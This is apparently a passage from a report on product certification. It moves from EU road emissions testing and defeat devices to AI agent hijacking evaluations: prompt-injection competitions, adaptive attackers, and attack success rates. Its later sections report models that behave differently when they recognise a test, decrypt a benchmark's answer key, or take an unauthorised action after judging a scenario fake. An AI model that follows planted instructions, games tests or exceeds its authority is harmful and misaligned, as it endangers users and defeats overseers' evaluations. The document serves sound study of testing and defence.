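The driver may not accelerate too hard, or too gently, which would make the car look cleaner than it is. The rules therefore set a minimum relative positive acceleration (RPA) and a maximum for speed multiplied by acceleration. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the test, describes a further check based on carbon dioxide. The tester divides the trip into overlapping stretches, and in enough of them the carbon dioxide per kilometre must be close to the laboratory figure. If the car emits much more carbon dioxide over the whole trip than in the laboratory, the tester scales the pollution result down to allow for the harder driving.

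### What Europe gave up in repeatability

The Californian measurements show how much road results can vary. Car A emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on its first run along the motorway route and 0.81 on its second, when it was in rush-hour traffic and burning soot out of its particle filter. Both results were far above the limit, so the verdict would have been the same on either run, as it was with the twelve Citations in the American crash tests.

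On most routes the two runs agreed much more closely than that. For Car B, the standard deviation was between 2% and 28% of the average. In the laboratory it was 27% for Car A and 13% for Car B, so the road results were not clearly less repeatable, although two or three runs are too few for a firm comparison. The choice of route mattered more. Car C's emissions were close to the limit on city streets and almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, so two testers who chose different routes could have reached opposite verdicts.

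That mountain trip would not be valid under European rules, because it climbs about 1,000 metres in a 59 km round trip, or some 1,700 metres per 100 km, and the limit is 1,200. The limits on a valid trip make results more comparable, but they also exclude the conditions in which Car C did worst.

### Enforcing a limit on every valid trip

The 2016 regulation states that a single road test before approval cannot cover all relevant traffic and weather. A pass therefore creates only a "presumption of conformity", which may be reassessed through further road tests. The manufacturer must ensure that the car stays within the limit on any valid test throughout its normal life. This requirement resembles NHTSA's rule about the word "any".

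If a car fails on the road, an authority can check the record of the trip to see whether the instruments were working and whether the speeds, temperature and hills were within the rules. It doesn't have to recreate the same traffic and wind. Two laboratories can agree on whether the trip was valid even though neither can repeat it. A car that exceeds the NOx limit on one valid trip in twenty has broken the rule, even if it passes when tested again.

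The approval test alone is not enough to find such a car. One random trip would expose it 5% of the time, and ten independent trips 40%. The regulation therefore requires makers to let independent parties test their cars, for instance by supplying exhaust adapters. Later rules added checks on cars in use, up to five years or 100,000 km. These checks cover a sample of cars, so one badly maintained car doesn't make the whole model fail. Makers must also publish their approval results. If a maker declares maximum emissions below the legal limit, it must take corrective action when its cars exceed the declared value, after an allowance for measurement error.

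### The allowance for measurement error

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the rules multiply the legal limit by a conformity factor:

$$\text{highest permitted reading} = \text{conformity factor} \times \text{Euro 6 limit}$$

Euro 6 is the EU's emissions standard for cars approved since 2014, and its NOx limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre.

| Stage | Conformity factor for NOx | Highest permitted reading |
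|---|---|---|
| New types from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Original plan for January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Final Euro 6d rule | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, new types from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Like NHTSA's informal allowance in its truck-braking tests, the conformity factor gives the maker the benefit of the doubt, with the advantage that it is written into the rule. But the original factor of 2.1 was generous. If the instruments were exactly right, a car emitting 150 mg/km would pass at nearly twice the legal limit.

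Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors because they wanted to keep polluting cars off their streets, and at first they won. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) reports the court's finding that the Commission had no power to change the Euro 6 limits by applying factors to them. The court added that the factors made such a large difference that nobody could know whether a car met the Euro 6 standard. It annulled only the NOx values, but kept them in effect for a time so that legislators could replace them.

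The Commission proposed a law to restore the factors. The European Parliament wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022, but the member states' governments refused to do so without better instruments. The two sides were still deadlocked in April 2021.

In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the cities' victory (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It held that the approval law, which governs access to the market, doesn't stop cities from restricting local traffic, so the factors did not directly concern the cities and they had no right to sue. The court did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors. A maker can challenge a refusal of approval if it thinks the test is too strict, but it is much harder for people who breathe the exhaust to challenge a lenient test.

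The factor fell anyway, from 1.43 to 1.10 for NOx and from 1.5 to 1.34 for the number of particles, according to ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022). DieselNet reports that the Joint Research Centre's reviews of the instruments had supported 1.32 for NOx in 2020 and 1.23 in 2021. The final NOx figure is lower still, but the Commission changed how results are calculated at the same time, so the numbers may not be directly comparable. The new rules treat the factor as a margin for measurement error, and the corrected result must meet the Euro 6 limit itself. Euro 7, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps the NOx limit of 80 mg/km for diesel cars and adds on-board monitoring of emissions in daily use.

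### Cleaner cars and remaining loopholes

Successive standards cut the NOx limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 mg/km, according to the Joint Research Centre, but road emissions did not fall by as much before the road test was introduced. According to DieselNet, the test greatly improved compliance "under most operating conditions" because makers had to fit more robust NOx controls. This inference is reasonable, since a diesel that emitted four to seven times the limit on a valid trip would fail even with an allowance of 2.1 times the limit.

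The rules are still more lenient for tests in extreme conditions. Britain's Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit divides results by 1.6 if the temperature drops below 3°C during a test. A diesel emitting 180 mg/km in such a test therefore counts as emitting 112.5 mg/km, which is within the limit under the 1.43 factor. The unit also publishes the raw results.

Carmakers may still use "auxiliary emission strategies", settings that change the emissions controls in particular conditions, if they can justify them. A tester who measures high NOx must then determine whether the cause is a permitted strategy or a defeat device. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) requires cars approved under the later stages of Euro 6e to signal when such a strategy is running, and makers to supply documents that explain it. The Commission must also publish a yearly list of any strategies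 that authorities reject. These measures help with honest or careless makers, but a dishonest maker could make the signal misleading too, because the maker writes the software that produces it.

A car's software might also recognise the road test. The test equipment adds weight and attaches to the exhaust pipe, and some tests done outside the approval process may read data from the engine's computer. These are weaker clues than a motionless steering wheel, because a heavy load or a mechanic's diagnostic tool can look similar to the software. A roadside instrument that measures the exhaust of passing cars would give it none of these clues.

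### Publishing the range and drawing the test late

An authority can apply the European approach to other products by publishing the range of possible tests and the acceptance criterion, then choosing the specific test only after the maker has fixed the design. The maker can then prepare only for the range as a whole. This method doesn't depend on secrecy, whereas a secret list of tests is useless once it leaks. If the maker later updates the software, the authority has to choose again.

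Drawing the test late stops a manufacturer from tuning a product to it, but the product can still detect that it is being tested. The road test addresses this problem because its trips fall within ordinary driving. A random schedule on rollers would not have solved it. The same weakness matters when AI models can detect that they are being tested.

The European rule sets the range of valid trips but doesn't specify how often each kind should come up. A lenient tester can choose mild weather and a flat route, while a determined one can look for the worst valid trip. Publishing probabilities and drawing trips at random, as the Michigan team does with simulated traffic, would make results from different testers more comparable and let an authority estimate how often a car model exceeds the emissions limit. The authority could still allow testers to search for the worst trips separately.

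Makers can test their cars in advance by driving their own random trips. This answers the objection that they need to know beforehand whether a car complies, which was the Sixth Circuit's reason for demanding objective tests. To show a failure rate below 1%, the zero-failure formula requires 299 trips without a failure, or about 600 hours at two hours each. A large maker can afford this, and the first regulation exempted small makers.

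But the duty covers every valid trip, so the maker also needs a safety margin. If results vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 15% of the average and follow a bell curve, a car has to average about 60 mg/km, a quarter below the Euro 6 limit, to stay under 88 mg/km on 99.9% of trips. The EU eased this burden by first using the road test only for monitoring and then tightening the factor in stages.

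The objection is stronger for products whose range of tests is harder to define. Speed, slope and temperature account for much of the difficulty of a diesel engine's task, so its maker can tell which trips will be hardest. No similarly short list covers everything a driverless car's camera might see, and the carmaker could know the full published range and still not know where in it the car would fail.

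## Hijacking tests for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out tasks for a user. The software around the model gives it the developer's instructions, the user's request and any text the agent has collected so far. The model replies with an action, and the software performs it and adds the result to the text. This loop repeats until the task is finished.

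In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent is likely to read. The agent's model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from its user. An agent asked to summarise the day's email might also forward private messages to a stranger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 warns that one email containing planted instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, could hijack every agent that summarises it.

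A tester can simulate thousands of attacks on an AI agent without a track, dummies or good weather. But an attacker can write anything, so an authority can't publish a range of test conditions for attacks as it can for a car's speed or an engine's temperature.

### The same agent, a new attacker

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much a test result depends on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiments, which used AgentDojo, a public test set from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging system and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a harmless task and comes across hidden instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI tested agents running on Claude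 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that was then among the most resistant to hijacking.

The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment.

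An authority with a limit of 20% would have approved the agent on the first figure and refused the same agent on the second. Both figures are correct, but they come from tests against different adversaries.

The fixed test is much easier to reproduce. CAISI released its version of the test set as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so any laboratory can run the same scenarios. Laboratories do have to use that version, because CAISI fixed bugs in the standard scenarios and added more harmful tasks, such as running an attacker's program. If a laboratory writes its own attacks, the result will depend partly on the laboratory's skill.

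An average over several tasks can also hide the most important result. CAISI measured separate success rates for five tasks an attacker might want done, from sending a harmless email to stealing large files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the rates varied widely. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It rarely completed the large theft, but even a low rate matters when the harm is that serious. An authority could set a separate limit for each task, as the FIDO Alliance does for each type of fake face.

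### Attackers who can try again

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. If the tries are independent, an attack with a 10% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. With a 1% chance per try, the figure is about 22%.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some combinations of task and attack probably work nearly every time and others almost never, so the average rate per try is a poor guide to the results of repeated tries.

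VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If each try had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight tries would have been enough to reach about 79%. A certifier therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly, because calculating the result from a single-try rate can greatly exaggerate the risk.

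The definition of the adversary also has to include the number of attempts it is allowed. An attacker can easily send an agent's user another email, but each attempt gives the user or the provider another chance to notice. An authority could reasonably allow more attempts against an agent that reads email unattended than against one whose user approves each action.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

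The gap between fixed and adaptive tests appears in more than one model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop hijacking and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers from the model. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack algorithm not adapted to the defence. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

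The team used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated: one followed mathematical gradients, one learned by trial and error, and one repeatedly varied attacks and kept the most successful. All three worked in a similar loop, proposing an attack, scoring the model's response and using the score to improve the next attempt. For the fourth, more than 500 people took part in a competition.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both defences with the search algorithm. The human participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

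This is strong evidence that a low score on a fixed list doesn't show that a defence works. It is less useful for ranking the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one and mostly kept the original study's test set. They warn that the percentages are therefore not necessarily comparable. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas a commercial agent may combine several.

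Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A certifier might prefer to score the effort, as smart-card laboratories do. Nasr and colleagues would object that a defence provides no real security if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Their objection is stronger for agents than for bank cards, because once someone has found an attack text that works, anyone can copy it with no further effort.

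### What the competitions found

Public competitions bring in more attackers than a laboratory could employ. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the company Gray Swan ran an online arena that offered money to people who could make AI agents break their rules. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They made 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

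The organisers then used the competition data to build a test set. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports attack success rates near 100% on it for every agent tested, compared with 3.4% in the competition. The competition figure includes clumsy and experimental attempts, while the organisers meant the test set to be difficult, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the attempts.

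A second competition focused on hijacking through hidden instructions. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that participants also had to keep the user from noticing. An acceptance criterion based on the agent's final message would miss such an attack, so a tester has to check what the agent did with its tools. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once.

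All 13 models would therefore have failed under a rule that allowed no successful attacks. But they differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and the more capable models were not always more resistant, so a buyer can't infer an agent's resistance from its general ability.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that attacks have a rough order of difficulty, so an authority could grade a new agent by the hardest attacks it withstands, much as it might grade a car by the hardest simulated driver it can handle. The grade would not reveal weaknesses unique to that agent.

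The number of attacks in a test set is a poor measure of its coverage. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection may contain the same attack many times, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. The driving-test software that produced 52 crashes, only four of them distinct, had the same problem. A certifier should therefore count distinct kinds of attack.

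### Results from 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing results from both fixed and adaptive tests. Gray Swan developed the fixed test with CAISI, the UK institute and AI companies. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen from Gray Swan's competitions because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

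The adaptive test used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without "probes", which look for hidden instructions in the output of the agent's tools before the model acts on it. All four models used extended reasoning.

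| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 went from second best to worst without probes, and Fable 5.1 went from third to first with them. A buyer comparing certificates based on the first attacker would have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 ranked higher under the stronger attacker.

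Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test more permissive than real attacks. The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, whereas CAISI held some tasks back. Anthropic also argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but less so about a product that any attacker can buy and practise on.

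Each result is based on 8,000 attempts, 200 in each of 40 scenarios, but the attempts within a scenario are far from independent. If an agent had resisted every attempt, a certifier could conclude from the zero-failure formula only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 7% of similar scenarios were vulnerable to this attacker. The certifier would learn more from additional scenarios than from more attempts at the existing ones.

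The verdict also depends on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. With probes on, only 2.05% of the first attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can try 200 times.

Results were much better for agents that browse the web. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a fixed test for Fable 5.1 and doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them.

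### Which system did the laboratory test?

When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like dangerous cybersecurity work, a safeguard passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the first attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the result listed for Fable 5.1 mostly measures Opus 4.8.

With the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The zero-failure formula, which would put its failure rate below about 0.1%, does not apply because it requires a random sample, and the safeguard had already removed the requests it flagged as dangerous. A certificate should therefore cover the whole product, including its safeguards and any models that take over from the main one.

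A small configuration error can also invalidate a comparison. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning, because the default setting for newer models had changed. Another laboratory following the published description would have tested a different configuration. Testers therefore have to record every setting in the test document, including those they leave at the default.

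The fixed test also changes. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a hijacking rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries, and in September Anthropic reported 4.8%. In between, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan had begun to include requests that another model answered. The rise doesn't show that Opus 5 had become weaker, because new cases can move an average in either direction.

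Gray Swan takes its attacks from competitions, which also favours new models. Participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting test. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not in the competitions, which makes the comparison fairer but means that none of the attacks were written for the models being compared.

### What laws and standards require

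Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The article refers to standardised protocols but doesn't name any, define an adversary or set an acceptance criterion. It covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, so a company could comply without measuring how often an attacker can hijack one customer's email agent.

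A company can use the Act's voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Code sets general requirements for evaluations, but each company defines its own risk scenarios and criteria for acceptable risk. A developer can therefore choose the threshold for its own product, which Levy and Perl's two-stage rule is meant to prevent. Anthropic says its internal compliance framework covers the Code, among other rules.

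Article 15 of the EU AI Act is closer to the hijacking problem. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It partly defines the adversary by naming several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't set a test procedure or specify what level is appropriate. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that only manages someone's diary would probably not count as high-risk.

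Technical standards could supply the missing procedure. As part of its 42119 series on testing AI, ISO/IEC has been working on a specification for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. The specification could make laboratories' methods more alike without setting a pass mark, as ISO/IEC 30107-3 did for tests that use fake faces and fingerprints.

In the United States, CAISI asked companies in January 2026 how they measure and improve the security of agents. MeriTalk reports that CAISI wanted the answers for future guidelines and evaluation methods. The request for information does not set a procedure, adversary or acceptance criterion. For now, CAISI's experiments are more useful to a certifier because they include a working procedure and describe a set of attacks, but they have no pass mark and are not binding.

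Private certification standards can be developed faster than legislation. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines certification with insurance and calls for regular adversarial testing by an outside party, which is a more specific procedure than the AI Act's. But it mainly specifies the safeguards and tests a company must have, rather than a maximum attack success rate against a standard adversary, so two certified agents may have been tested by attackers of very different skill. The insurer still has a reason to demand good tests, because it pays when an insured agent causes harm.

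### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Nobody has to program this, because a language model can pick up clues from an unlikely story, an invented company name or a task that looks like a known test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

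Anthropic's measure for 2026 is stricter, because it counts cases where awareness of a test affected the model's behaviour. An AI investigator examines readings of the model's internal activity, and a second model scores the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures: 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. (Mythos and Fable are the same models with different safeguards.) cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. A certifier would need to know both to correct a test result.

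AI agents can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

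A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large improvement instead. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task. It can also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line both identifies the task as a test and hints at what it measures.

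A model that recognizes a test can also try to find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified a published test of web searching and decrypted its answer key. An agent with web access might find the published scenarios and pass criteria for a hijacking test, so an authority would need new scenarios for each assessment.

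Checking a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found transcripts in which the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1 indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, though it never wrote this. It behaved well in some of these transcripts, but in others it took an unauthorised action, apparently because it had concluded that the setting was fake.

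A certifier can measure the effect by running each scenario with and without an added clue that it is a test, and comparing the results. This would reveal a model like Fable 5.2 in peralice's task, but not one that recognises both versions as tests. Comparing test results with ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, handles that problem better, but a laboratory can't plant attacks in real customers' inboxes. It could instead open ordinary accounts on the live product, fill them with realistic messages and attack those.

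### When an update outdates the certificate

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A certificate limited to Fable 5.1 would have covered the newest Fable model for 69 days, less than the three person-months that smart-card laboratories spend on a new chip. If a certificate issued in June had covered every version of Claude Fable, it would have included two later versions that nobody had yet tested.

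An update can considerably change an agent's resistance to hijacking. Without probes, the stronger coding attacker's success rate fell from 86.87% against Fable 5 to 56.87% against Fable 5.1, mostly because of how the safeguards divided requests between models. A company could adjust such safeguards without changing the version number, so the number alone would not identify the product that passed the test.

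Automated attackers make frequent testing affordable. Gray Swan can train an attacker once, freeze it and run it on each new version of an agent, which gives a certification authority a repeatable test. Another laboratory with a copy of the attacker could check the result. But because the attacker doesn't change, developers may gradually learn to defend against it in particular.

A certificate can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. The attack success rate against an unchanged Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because Gray Swan had trained a better attacker. An authority would therefore have to commission new attacks regularly, even for agents that had not been updated, and give every certificate an expiry date.
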